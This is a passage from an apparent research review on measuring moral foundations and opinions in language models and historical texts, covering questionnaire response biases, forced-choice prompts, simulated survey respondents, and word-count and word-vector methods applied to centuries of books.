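Comparing the two orders before averaging exposes the model that picks the first option, but not the one that always picks the digit 3, because each digit keeps its meaning when the list is reversed. To catch that one, the researcher has to change the labels, for instance by replacing the digits with letters and then reassigning the letters. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to models, can do both. The two unscored items expose all three faulty models, since anyone who understands the items will rate the math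 item very low and the other very high. These items may be even more useful for detecting faulty models than for detecting careless people, and researchers could easily add more like them.

A flat profile also affects comparisons with political groups. Suppose liberals average 4 on care and fairness, 2 on loyalty and authority, and 1 on purity, while conservatives average 3 on everything. A model that scores 2.5 throughout differs from the liberals by a total of 5.5 points and from the conservatives by only 2.5, although it has no views. Real conservatives weigh the foundations more evenly than liberals, so a tendency toward middling answers could explain part of Abdulhai and colleagues' conservative result. It can't explain all of it, because DaVinci2 put fairness and care highest and authority lowest. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same effect in large opinion surveys, where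 models appeared most similar to the groups whose answers were most evenly divided.

The biases remain large in later studies. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of its samples and found that the average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be a full point on the MFQ's scale. The models in that study favored options near the end of the list. *GYROval* (2026) says the size of option bias is well established but its direction is disputed. It cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the same position up to 91.67 percent of the time. Telling the model that the options were in random order or asking it to reason first did not help. Brucks and Toubia removed the bias only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt.

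### Forced choices and open answers

Many models avoid giving opinions, so researchers often instruct them to pick an option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tests how this affects results on the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree," with no neutral one. Ten of the twelve earlier studies it reviews had forced models to choose.

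When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, four of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer. The most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to 75.8 percent of the propositions. Of the 100 invalid answers the researchers read, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 included arguments for both sides. Only 6 were outright refusals. A person who gave arguments for both sides might be undecided, but the test has no way to record this.

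Stronger instructions affected the models differently. One version added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and another that the user's grandmother would also die. The two GPT-3.5 models complied with each forcing instruction at least 80.6 percent of the time. Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped when the prompt included threats, and the GPT-4 models hardly ever complied. Two models may therefore need different prompts to give usable scores, and the difference in prompts then contributes to the difference in scores.

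The wording of the question affected the answers even when models had to choose one. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten nearly identical versions of the question, asking for the model's "view," "opinion," "thoughts" and so on. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its thoughts and disagreed when asked for its view. It contradicted itself like this on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 14. Rewording the question could move a model across the test's political chart by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

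In the last experiment, the models wrote texts such as blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in writing, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition, though some such switches would be expected if multiple choice only added noise. This suggests that the multiple-choice format pushed the models toward agreeing, perhaps because the "agree" options came last. The same push would raise all five MFQ scores, since none of the scored items is reversed.

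Open answers are probably closer to what a model would tell an ordinary user, but they were not stable either. GPT-3.5 still took both sides of 13 propositions, depending on the prompt, and Mistral did so on 10. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that putting a question in yes-or-no form significantly changed the answers of several models in English, German and Polish.

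The best argument for forced choice is practical. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) compares millions of responses across personas and prompts, which would be far too expensive with long written answers. It also cites work by David Rozado showing that models lean in the same political direction on many different tests. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support this, since both models stayed on the left-libertarian side of the chart with all ten wordings. Forced choice may be good enough to show which way a model leans, if the tests don't all share the same format bias. It is not precise enough to draw conclusions from a half-point gap between two models' fairness scores.

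### Whether newer models are steadier

Röttger and colleagues thought later models might be more consistent, as developers trained them more thoroughly toward a fixed set of preferences. The evidence since then is mixed. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites five audits from 2024 to 2026 in which small changes to the order, wording or labels of the answers altered results on moral, cultural or political tests. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with World Values Survey items that found several models significantly sensitive to wording. In Münker's political study, repeated answers from Qwen 72B varied 14 times as much as those from the smaller Mixtral 8x7B, and size did not predict consistency in general.

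There are also signs of improvement. In the 2026 personality study of 56 models described earlier, the proprietary models had less response bias than the open ones. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and found that rewording the prompt changed their accuracy only slightly. However, these models were estimating what share of the public would choose each answer rather than answering as respondents.

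None of these studies gave older and newer models the same questionnaire with the same changes of wording, so there is no direct measure of the trend. The strongest current models probably give steadier answers than GPT-3.5. But historical language models are small and their training text is limited, so the results for small models of 2023 are likely a better guide to how they will behave.

Steady answers are also not enough. DaVinci3 gave the same answer every time to five of the first ten MFQ items, and the invented model that always picks 3 is perfectly steady.

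### Whether the items of a foundation hang together

People's answers to the items for a given foundation correlate, and so do their scores on related foundations. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses data from 1,282 Norwegians as a benchmark. Care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and loyalty, authority and purity correlated with each other at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between these two groups of foundations were much weaker, from 0.08 to 0.37. If models' answers lack this structure, averaging the six answers for a foundation does not measure the same thing as it does in people.

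The most thorough test of this kind concerns personality. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues began with a 50-item questionnaire that includes reversed items, so an extravert should agree with some statements about sociability and disagree with others. To calculate a respondent's agree bias, they flipped the reversed items' scores onto the same scale as the ordinary items, then subtracted the reversed items' average from the ordinary items' average. On a five-point scale, the bias averaged close to zero among about a million people, but was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

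Agree bias is twice b in the earlier equation for response bias, so these models' answers were 0.3 to 0.75 points too high on average. The MFQ would not have revealed this because it has no reversed items.

Sühr and colleagues then collected 100 completed copies of a 60-item personality questionnaire from each model, using a different short persona each time, such as someone who loves to hike. They looked for the five groups of items that human answers reliably form, such as extraversion and agreeableness. None of the models reproduced these groups. GPT-4's answers showed some separation between ordinary and reversed items, and the other two models' answers showed less. Without personas or another way to make the answers differ, each model's answers varied too little to run the analysis, even at higher temperatures. This confirms in practice that repeated answers from one model can't be treated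 as answers from a sample of respondents.

The personas may be the reason the expected structure did not appear. A line about hiking gives little information about how conscientious someone is, so the answers might vary mostly at random. But using the questionnaire on models requires some set of respondents in which that structure does appear, and there was none in this study.

For moral scales, Kirgis took the more promising approach of treating each of the 21 models as one respondent. Models that judged loyalty violations harshly also tended to judge authority and sanctity violations harshly, as people do. But care was not strongly related to fairness and was correlated with sanctity and authority, a pattern that moral foundations theory does not predict. Kirgis suggests that every developer works to prevent toxic output, which could raise the care scores of otherwise different models.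 The correlations are quite uncertain because there were only 21 models, many of them close relatives from the same company. Most other work has not examined whether models' answers are related to one another as people's are. According to *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, earlier comparisons of models with survey data treated each question as independent, so a model could match the public's answer to every question while combining the answers in ways that no actual person would.

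The strongest evidence that models distinguish the foundations comes from their internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that each foundation corresponds to a separate direction in these activations. The directions appear while the model is learning to predict text, and later training modifies them. Changing the activations along a direction changed the model's moral judgments predictably. These results make it more plausible that a model trained on old text would also learn some distinction between foundations, such as between cruelty and disloyalty. They don't validate the MFQ scores, since a model can represent purity well and still choose an answer because it is listed first.

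### Whether scores predict judgments in scenarios

Churchgoing was the outside check on the scale of attitudes toward the church. For a model, the equivalent would be what it does in a concrete situation. Abdulhai and colleagues looked for this by having DaVinci2 talk to a fundraiser for Save the Children. They gave the model a one-sentence prompt that they had chosen because it raised one of the foundation scores, or a political label, and then recorded the average donation over 20 conversations:

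| Prompt | Average donation |
|---|---|
| Would sacrifice itself for its country (raises loyalty) | $144.87 |
| Believes rich and poor deserve equity (raises fairness) | $108.07 |
| Believes in traditional roles (raises authority) | $97.71 |
| No prompt | $92.66 |
| Does not like to cause harm (raises care) | $88.09 |
| Politically liberal | $95.86 |
| Politically conservative | $23.93 |

"Moral Foundations of Large Language Models" concludes that a model's scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) correlate with its behavior on other tasks. The experiment doesn't really show this, because the same prompt changed both the scores and the amount the model donated. A model told that it would sacrifice itself for its country may give generously because the prompt is about sacrifice. The amounts also fit the theory poorly. Conservatives tend to score higher on loyalty and authority,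 and the prompts that raised these scores increased donations, yet the conservative prompt cut them by about three quarters. A better test would give many different models the same prompt and check whether those with higher care scores donate more.

Studies that compare a model's questionnaire answers with its judgments of particular cases have mostly found a poor match. Kirgis reports that Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave models both the MFQ and the vignettes and found significant inconsistencies between the two. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, likewise describes a systematic gap between the principles models state and the judgments they make. People also fail to live up to their stated principles, but their MFQ scores still predict their other attitudes to some extent. Researchers have not yet established this for models.

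### What averaging and answer probabilities can repair

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) responds to these problems with MoralChoice, a survey designed for language models from the start. It presents 1,367 short scenarios with two possible actions each, rather than asking a model to describe its values, which would assume that the model is an agent with values to report. In about half of the scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian. The others are difficult, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life.

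Each scenario appears in six forms, made from three question templates and two orders of the actions. The researchers sample several answers to each form, calculate how often the model chooses each action, and average the result over the six forms. They also measure uncertainty in two parts, using entropy in bits:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within a form + disagreement between forms

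Two hypothetical models each split their answers evenly between two actions overall. The first always chooses whichever action is listed first, so it is certain within each form, but its answer flips with the order. Its total uncertainty of 1 bit is 0 bits within forms plus 1 bit between them. The second is evenly split in every form, so its 1 bit is all within forms. Only the second could reasonably count as undecided. Applied to the MFQ, this calculation would separate the model that always picks the first option from one with moderate views.

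Of the 28 models in the study, most chose the better action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the difficult ones. The exceptions were small models: OpenAI's three smallest gave confident answers that changed with the form of the question, partly because of the order of the options, while small models from Google and BigScience were consistent but unsure. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had clear preferences even in difficult cases, and those preferences were closely correlated (at least 0.75). Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced this agreement.

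Averaging over wordings corrects for the effects of the wordings that the researcher included, and the disagreement between forms shows how large those effects were. It can't correct a bias that all the forms share. For example, every MoralChoice form requires a choice between two actions, so averaging would not reveal that a model prefers to discuss both. The researcher also has to choose how to weight the forms, and different weights can give different results. When a model gave no valid answer to a form, Scherrer and colleagues recorded a probability of 0.5, which again makes a failure to answer look like an even split, though they report the share of invalid answers separately.

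Reading the answer probabilities directly removes the randomness of sampling, keeps information that a single answer discards, and works for base models too. But it doesn't correct a model's preference for certain letters or positions, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used this method when they found the bias toward A. They also cite work by Wang and colleagues (2024) showing that an instruction-tuned model's most probable first token may not match the answer it goes on to write. Many companies also don't provide the probabilities. Kirgis could get them only for xAI's models and some of OpenAI's, and averaged ten answers for the rest.

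Neither method shows whether a model has understood an item as its writers intended. A model that takes "disgusting" to mean "rude" will misread it in all six wordings and still show a clear preference among the answers.

### Base and post-trained models as simulated respondents

The studies so far treat a model as one respondent. Many social scientists instead want its answers to represent a population, and the stage of training then makes a large difference. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions, which had received instruction tuning and further training to make them useful assistants. It used 59 questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey.

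The models did two tasks. In emulation, a model answered each question 100 times in its own words as an interview participant. Another model then sorted the answers into the survey's categories. In estimation, the model stated what percentage of Americans would choose each category. The table gives the average error in each task, measured by how far the answers would have to move along the ordered categories to match the real survey. Guessing the same percentage for every category gives an error of 0.582.

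| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Base models were clearly better at emulation. Post-trained models kept giving nearly the same answer, with 8 to 14 times as much overlap in phrasing between answers as base models, and raising the temperature did not fix this. They also exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70 percent. Post-trained models were mostly better at estimation, and Claude Opus 4.6, which took part only in that task, had the lowest error (0.267). The advantage of base models in emulation is weaker on a measure that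 ignores the order of the categories, where they beat a baseline of equal percentages for every category in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training narrows a model's many possible voices to a single helpful assistant, which then has to play a survey participant. If so, a chatbot's MFQ score mainly reflects that assistant and reflects little of the range of moral views in the text the model learned from. Post-training alone could also produce much of any difference in scores between a historical base model and a present-day chatbot.

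Even good estimates are only about as accurate as a small sample of interviews. Bang and colleagues measured the accuracy of sixteen models by the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally accurate estimate on average. On 961 questions from established surveys, the models were as accurate as samples of 6 to 23 people. A sample of 23 would typically miss a 60–40 split by about 10 percentage points. Claude Fable 5.2 matched a sample of 345 people on questions from the General Social Survey but only 13 to 79 on the other surveys, and Bang and colleagues suspect that it had memorized some of the published results. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained, whose results they could not have memorized, the models matched samples of 7 to 49 people. They were less accurate for populations that are underrepresented online.

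Agreement between models was weak evidence that they were right. When the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best was off in the same direction 93 percent of the time. All sixteen models combined were about as informative as 25 people, barely more than the best model alone.

Pew conducted its survey in 2019, but the models Grief-Albert and colleagues tested had learned from text extending to 2024 or 2025. Whether such models represent opinion at one moment or a blend of several years is unclear. The possible blend is much wider than five years for TypewriterLM, which learned from two centuries of English. Its answer to an item about the roles of men and women could combine the views of 1720 with those of 1910.

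## Moral concerns measured directly in old texts

Books have dates, so researchers can score the texts themselves decade by decade and avoid blending two centuries. They also avoid the effects of asking a question, such as those of option order. But nobody wrote the texts as answers, so researchers need a rule for turning them into numbers. They can count moral words, measure whether writers used a given word more like the words for virtues or the words for vices, or compare passages with questionnaire items.

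### Moral words in a century of books

The psychologists who wrote the MFQ also compiled the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of words they associated with each foundation. In *Twentieth century morality*, Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019) looked up how often 304 of its terms appeared in the English part of Google Books in each year from 1900 to 2007. They expressed each term's yearly frequency as a percentage of its peak, then averaged the terms in each set, so a rare word counts as much as a common one. A sixth set covered morality in general, with words such as "good," "evil" and "wrong."

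| Word set | Trend from 1900 to 2007 |
|---|---|
| Care | Slow decline until about 1960, with short rises around the world wars; steep rise from about 1980 |
| Fairness | Nearly flat, then a decline from the late 1970s |
| Loyalty | Steady rise |
| Authority | Decline until about 1950, sharp rise to the late 1960s, sharp fall |
| Purity | Steep decline until about 1980, then a rebound |
| General morality | Steep decline until about 1980, then an equally steep rebound |

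These trends show how often writers used the words, regardless of what they were saying. The authority peak of the late 1960s was especially strong for words such as "defy," "disobey" and "rebel," which the dictionary lists as vices. A book praising rebellion therefore raises the authority count, even though a person who approved of rebellion would get a low authority score on the MFQ.

The steady rise in loyalty words combines two different trends. Positive terms such as "family," "group" and "nation" rose until about 1970 and then fell somewhat. Negative terms such as "enemy," "foreign" and "terrorist" were flat or falling until the mid-1960s and then rose steeply.

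The fairness words have a worse problem, which Wheeler and colleagues found by splitting each set of words at random into two halves and checking whether the halves followed the same course. Five sets had reliabilities between .90 and .99, but fairness had −.82. One half of the fairness words tended to rise when the other fell, so their nearly flat average describes neither half. The team had planned to test whether a morality of individual rights had displaced one of social order, but they dropped the question, partly because of this result and partly because loyalty, authority and purity did not move together either.

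A word list can be highly reliable without tracking changes in morals. If libraries bought fewer sermons as the century went on, "holy" and "pious" would become rarer together even if nobody's morals changed. Google Books draws mostly on university libraries, and some researchers think that it contains a growing share of scientific literature. Wheeler and colleagues answer that more science should have made moral words rarer, whereas some became more common. But "group", which is counted as a loyalty word, is common in scientific writing, so reports of clinical trials could account for part of the rise in loyalty words.

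Changes in meaning affect the counts too. Haslam had argued in earlier work that words such as "abuse," "bullying" and "trauma" have broadened over the past half-century. A broader word applies to more events, so writers would use it more often even if they described the same events as before. Haslam attributes the broadening to growing sensitivity to harm. That explanation is plausible, but a word count can't confirm it.

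*On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism* (Jetter, 2024) examines 15 million books in American and British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. Morally universal language became much rarer in all six collections between 1800 and 2000. This seems to contradict the common claim that humanity's circle of moral concern has expanded. However, writers may stop stating a principle once their readers take it for granted, and a growing share of technical books in every language may also have contributed to the decline.

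### Checking a word against its own period

Martins and Baumard (2022) give practical advice on these problems in *How to Develop Reliable Instruments to Measure the Cultural Evolution of Preferences*. They treat any word list written today as a first guess. The researcher starts with a few seed words from a thesaurus or a psychological questionnaire, then trains the program word2vec on texts from the period. Word2vec gives each word a vector, a list of numbers, and adjusts the vectors until words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. A word's nearest neighbors, the words with the most similar vectors, then show how writers used it.

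In the early modern English texts, "brawn," which a modern thesaurus gives as a synonym for strength, had neighbors including "snout," "anchovy," "veal" and "gingerbread." Writers were using it as a word for food, so the researchers removed it from the list for strength. They also had to add "spleen" to the list for anger. Researchers could use the same check on the MFQ's "disgusting" to see whether its neighbors in 1813 were words for filth or bad manners.

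Martins and Baumard also advise making several word lists for each construct and several for a contrasting one. In an earlier study of plays, they used prosociality, sympathy and trustworthiness as signs of cooperation, and authoritarianism, anger and strength as signs of dominance. A factor analysis of the word frequencies separated the two groups as they had hoped. This gives some reassurance about negation, since a word count treats "John is kind" and "John is not kind" the same. If playwrights had mostly used "kind" to complain about unkind people, the list containing it would probably not have grouped with the others.

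The score is then a ratio of the two kinds of words:

score = (A − B) / (A + B)

Suppose a play has 30 trust words and 20 strength words per 10,000 words. Its score is (30 − 20) / (30 + 20) = 0.2. If a later play has half as many of each, its score is still 0.2, whereas a plain count of trust words would fall by half. A ratio would therefore remove the effect of a growing share of scientific books, as long as those books diluted both kinds of words equally. It would not correct for a decline in sermons, which would remove far more purity words than care words.

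Before analyzing trends, the researcher should check that the score reflects known differences between texts. For example, tragedies are more concerned with power than comedies, so they should score lower on trust relative to strength. The trend analysis should account for prolific authors, whose work could otherwise look like a change in the culture, and include the calendar year to remove steady long-term trends.

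The main risk is that researchers who discard every list that fails a check will end up with one that matches their expectations. Martins and Baumard recommend publishing some of the planned tests in advance, which reduces this risk. But the checks with plays compare texts from the same era, so a score that separates comedies from tragedies in 1650 could still drift by 1750 if words for trust became more fashionable in all kinds of plays.

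### Slavery between virtue and vice

Word vectors can also do more than tidy up a word list. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used them to estimate how the moral standing of thousands of concepts changed between 1800 and 2000. They took a separate set of vectors for each decade and rotated the sets so that positions in different decades were comparable. Then they averaged the vectors of the dictionary's positive words to get a center for virtue, and did the same with its negative words for vice. A concept's probability of belonging with virtue depends on its distance from each center:

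p(virtue) = e^(−distance to virtue) / (e^(−distance to virtue) + e^(−distance to vice))

For example, if a concept's distance is 1.0 to virtue and 0.9 to vice, its probability of being virtuous is 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.407), or about 0.47. With other seed words, the same formula estimates whether a concept is morally relevant and which moral foundation it belongs to.

"Slavery" started near the border between virtue and vice in the early 1800s and moved toward vice over the next two centuries, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. "Democracy" moved toward virtue and ended closest to fairness. Both changes are small, as the charts cover log odds of only about −0.05 to 0.05, or probabilities of roughly 0.49 to 0.51. These values depend on how the vectors are scaled, so they indicate the direction of change but not how strongly people felt.

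The direction can also mislead because words for opposite things often occur in similar contexts. In an abolitionist pamphlet, "slavery" appears near "liberty" and "justice" as well as "cruelty," so its position near the border in 1800 may reflect an argument over slavery rather than indifference to it. Some apparent changes in moral standing are probably changes in meaning. "Humiliation" is among the ten nouns that moved fastest toward vice. Churches once held days of humiliation, on which people humbled themselves before God, but today the word mostly means being shamed by others. Xie's team cites "gay" as a word that became morally relevant because it gained a new sense.

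Xie and colleagues checked the method by removing one seed word at a time and having the program classify it from the rest. With vectors for the 1990s, it correctly classified 90 percent of the words as virtue or vice and put 59 percent in the right category out of ten, where chance would give 10 percent. Average accuracy across all decades from 1800 was similar. They also compared the estimates with present-day pleasantness ratings for about 12,000 words and found a correlation of 0.43.

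The third check used a 2013 Pew survey in which people in 40 countries judged eight topics, including divorce and gambling. The estimates correlated at 0.48 with the share of people who found each topic acceptable. With only eight topics, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so this result adds little evidence. Only the check on seed words covers periods before living memory, and it counts an answer as correct if it matches psychologists' 2009 classification of the word. The paper acknowledges that it has no ground truth for the changes it finds in earlier decades.

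Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026), in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, used data collected between 2011 and 2018, when volunteers gave the first words they thought of in response to more than 12,000 cue words. A cue word's moral relevance is the share of responses that are moral terms, so "smoking" would score 0.20 if 20 of its 100 responses were moral terms. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these scores from American texts of the 2000s. The network used information about which words occur next to each other, along with vectors from BERT, a language model trained on modern text. The researchers then applied it to texts from each earlier decade back to the 1850s.

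The network's predictions for present-day words outside its training data correlated well with the human scores, at about 0.67. But it learned the signs of a morally charged word from the language of the 2000s, so applying it to text from 1850 assumes that the same signs held then. BERT's vectors also bring in modern usage, as fine-tuned models do.

Ramezani and colleagues do better than Xie's team on historical checks, because they compare the scores with dated events. Names of countries and peoples became more morally relevant, and more negative, in decades when those countries and peoples were at war, although the differences were small (0.15 and 0.17 standard deviations). "Axis" had a large peak in the 1940s. Earlier research had found that people will pay less for products they consider morally bad, but in *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, products that became more morally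 negative tended to go up in price. The researchers reasonably suggest that rising prices may make people complain, but a check is much less useful if either result can be explained afterwards.

### Questionnaire items in classical Chinese

A third method compares the questionnaire's items with texts instead of putting them to a respondent. *Surveying the Dead Minds* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for classical Chinese, the written language of educated people in China for some two thousand years. One of the researchers, Mohammad Atari, also led the work on the MFQ-2.

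The researchers replaced the English items with passages of similar meaning from real Chinese works, rather than translating them. A program that recommends quotations found the passages, and the researchers removed unsuitable ones by hand. In Sixth Tone's *How AI Allows Us to Talk With Ancient Chinese People*, a researcher on the project gives an example about individualism. The modern item is about how important it is to express one's views when friends disagree. The program matched it with a Qing-era writer who enjoyed expressing his own views and was "disdainful of following others in matters of right and wrong."

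That match is quite close, but others pair a modern concept with an item about something else. In modern research, norm tightness is how strict a society's norms are and how little deviation people tolerate. One of its Chinese items, "Punish one to correct a hundred, execute one to caution ten thousand," is advice to rulers about deterrence. A village that strictly enforced its customs through gossip and shame would have tight norms, but its writings might not resemble this item.

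To score a text, the researchers use a language model to turn each questionnaire item and each paragraph into a vector. They calculate the cosine similarity between the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A paragraph with similarities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15 to three items on collectivism would score 0.30, the average. Chen and colleagues first trained the model on 60 percent of a collection of 21,539 paragraphs from works with titles such as "filial piety" and "sense of shame," so that paragraphs with similar titles got similar vectors. Chinese authors and editors had chosen those titles, which is an advantage over using an English dictionary.

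A text can be similar to an item without agreeing with it. An essay against harsh punishment would share many words and ideas with the item on executions, so it could score high on tightness. The Sixth Tone article describes the scores in a later study as showing how strongly a writer agreed with a statement. If that study also used cosine similarity, this description overstates what the scores show.

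The best evidence for the method concerns the New Policies, a set of reforms that the chancellor Wang Anshi introduced in eleventh-century China. Another scholar had already recorded the attitudes of 137 major officials toward the reforms. Chen and colleagues scored these officials' surviving prose for traditionalism and, using items from the MFQ-2, for respect for authority. Among the 56 officials whose degree of support had been measured, those who scored higher on authority tended to support the reforms less (a correlation of −0.47), as did those who scored higher on traditionalism (−0.44). A cruder measure that covered 108 officials gave correlations of −0.31 and −0.28.

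This resembles the comparison of churchgoers and non-churchgoers in Cronbach and Meehl's example, and it is the only check in these studies that uses what particular people of the period did or supported. The check could still be partly circular: if the officials' collected prose includes memorials against the reforms, the program may have measured the political dispute rather than a general respect for authority. Repeating the comparison without any text that mentions the reforms would test this.

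The check also compares officials from the same century with each other. If a change in literary style had raised everyone's authority score by the same amount, the correlations would be just as strong. So, like validation within a single country, the correlations support ranking Song officials but not comparing the Song with the Qing several centuries later.

According to Sixth Tone, the later study makes such comparisons across almost 10,000 texts written between 770 BC and 1911. It finds that collectivism declined when the climate cooled between the third and sixth centuries, and that regions with strong clans put more emphasis on care as well as loyalty and authority. The regional result seems safer, at least where it compares local histories of similar date and type. A trend over 2,600 years could reflect changes in genre, in the purposes of writing and in which books later scholars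 chose to copy.

### Modern categories in the text measures

None of these methods gets away from present-day categories, though they bring them in at different points:

| Method | What present-day people supply | What the period supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | The terms and their division into foundations | How often writers used each term |
| Xie and colleagues' vectors | Seed words for virtue, vice and each foundation | The contexts of each word in each decade |
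| Ramezani and colleagues' network | A moral dictionary, word associations and BERT | The words and sentences of each decade |
| Matched items | The constructs and the final choice of quotations | The wording of the items and the titles used in training |

The choice of which words to count, and how to classify them, can be arbitrary. Wheeler and colleagues count "family" as a loyalty word, whereas Ramezani and colleagues remove it and "community" because people often use them without any moral meaning. The dictionary also listed "war" as a virtue word, under loyalty, until Ramezani's team reclassified it as negative using modern ratings of how pleasant words are. Those ratings might not match how a general in 1850 saw war.

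Lists of forbidden acts allow a more direct test of the categories, because their compilers decided what belonged together. Feder's 2025 test of moral categories used ancient taboo lists. The Babylonian incantation series *Šurpu* names offenses that might have brought a curse on a sufferer, listing the use of false scales and sleeping with a neighbor's wife alongside eating what is taboo to one's god. A modern reader can sort these into fairness, loyalty and purity, but that doesn't show that the compilers saw three kinds of wrong. A researcher could test whether they did by checking if offenses from the same foundation appear next to each other more often than in a shuffled list.

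### When agreement with a model is evidence

Models trained on successive decades might give lower and lower purity scores on the MFQ while purity words become rarer in Google Books over the same decades. The two results may not be independent evidence, because both may draw on the same library's books. Harvard's library supplied nearly all of TypewriterLM's training text, and it was also one of the libraries whose books Google scanned.

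The problem is easier to see with each score divided into parts:

text measure = A + S + E₁

model score = A + S + E₂

Here A is the attitude of the period, S is the effect of which texts are in the collection, and E₁ and E₂ are errors specific to each method. If these parts vary independently from decade to decade, the covariance between the two scores is the variance of A plus the variance of S. If S varies three times as much as A, three quarters of the agreement comes from changes in the collection. (Shared categories add to this, since the same psychologists wrote the MFQ and the dictionary.)

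Agreement of this kind still suggests that the model's answers reflect something in its training text rather than a preference for certain digits, which is worth establishing for a small historical model. To support a claim about the period as well, the text measure should come from writing that was not in the training data and that reached us by a different route, such as private letters or court testimony. The two scores then have different selection effects, and if those effects are unrelated, the covariance between the scores contains only the variance of A. Holding back a random tenth of the library's books would not achieve this, because those books went through the same selection as the rest.

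The match should also be specific. Two measures can easily both decline by chance, but they are less likely to rank five foundations in the same order or change suddenly in the same decade by chance. Researchers could also borrow the idea from the case of the Song officials. They might train one model on the writings of a reform's supporters and another on those of its opponents, leave out everything about the reform, and see whether the authority scores differ in the expected direction.

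Disagreement between two measures can be easier to interpret when both use the same texts. If purity words become much rarer in the training texts while the models' purity scores stay level, a difference in the choice of texts cannot be the reason. The questionnaire may be missing a change in the writing, or writers may have mentioned chastity less often while approving of it as much as before. A historian could check whether their approval changed by reading a sample of the passages that mention chastity from each decade.

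## The proposal to survey past populations through language models

Historians can read what people wrote about chastity in 1850 but cannot survey them. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (2024), Varnum, Baumard and colleagues proposed building language models from the writings of past societies and using them as simulated participants in psychological studies. Two of the four psychologists had already used other methods for the same purpose. Nicolas Baumard had applied word lists to early modern plays, and Mohammad Atari had scored classical Chinese texts.

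### Simulated Vikings and Romans

Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the proposed uses. Researchers might compare how cooperative Vikings, ancient Romans and early modern Japanese were in economic games, or study attitudes to gender roles among ancient Persians or medieval Europeans. In an interview for Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, Michael Varnum added a use from evolutionary psychology. Men and women worldwide differ on average in how many sexual partners they want, and Varnum would be more confident that this difference is part of human nature if models of much older societies showed it too.

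That example is risky because men wrote most of what survives from those societies. A model answering as a woman would draw largely on men's ideas about women, so a stereotype shared by male writers in many periods would look like a universal difference between the sexes.

Varnum's optimism is based on two findings about current models. In one project, simulated participants took part in 70 survey experiments, and their results correlated at about 0.9 with those from real people. Other research found that current models resemble people in Western, English-speaking countries more than people elsewhere, which suggests that a model reflects the psychology of the people who wrote its training text. This second finding supports the idea that models trained on older text would give different answers. The correlation is weaker support for Varnum's optimism, because a uniform bias would not lower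 it and because researchers could calculate it only by comparing the model with real participants.

The amount of surviving text is another limit. The Vikings left mostly short runic inscriptions, and Icelandic Christians wrote down the sagas centuries later. Latin literature up to about AD 200 comes to less than ten million words. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, a study of models trained on old Polish text, estimates that a million words can support a model of about a hundred thousand parameters. At that ratio, a Roman model could have about a million parameters, while GPT-1900 has roughly three thousand times as many. A more capable Roman model would require fine-tuning a present-day model on Latin, and Underwood and colleagues found that expert readers could still tell fine-tuned output from real period text. Varnum expects the first studies to go back only 100 or 150 years, which is much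 more realistic.

Varnum and colleagues concede that surviving texts are probably not a representative sample, since elites wrote most of them, and that this could make it hard to generalize from the models. In the Scientific American interview, Varnum suggested two partial remedies. Researchers could adjust the model or weight its answers using what psychologists know about the effects of social class today. They could also check the answers against other historical records that reflect a wider part of the population.

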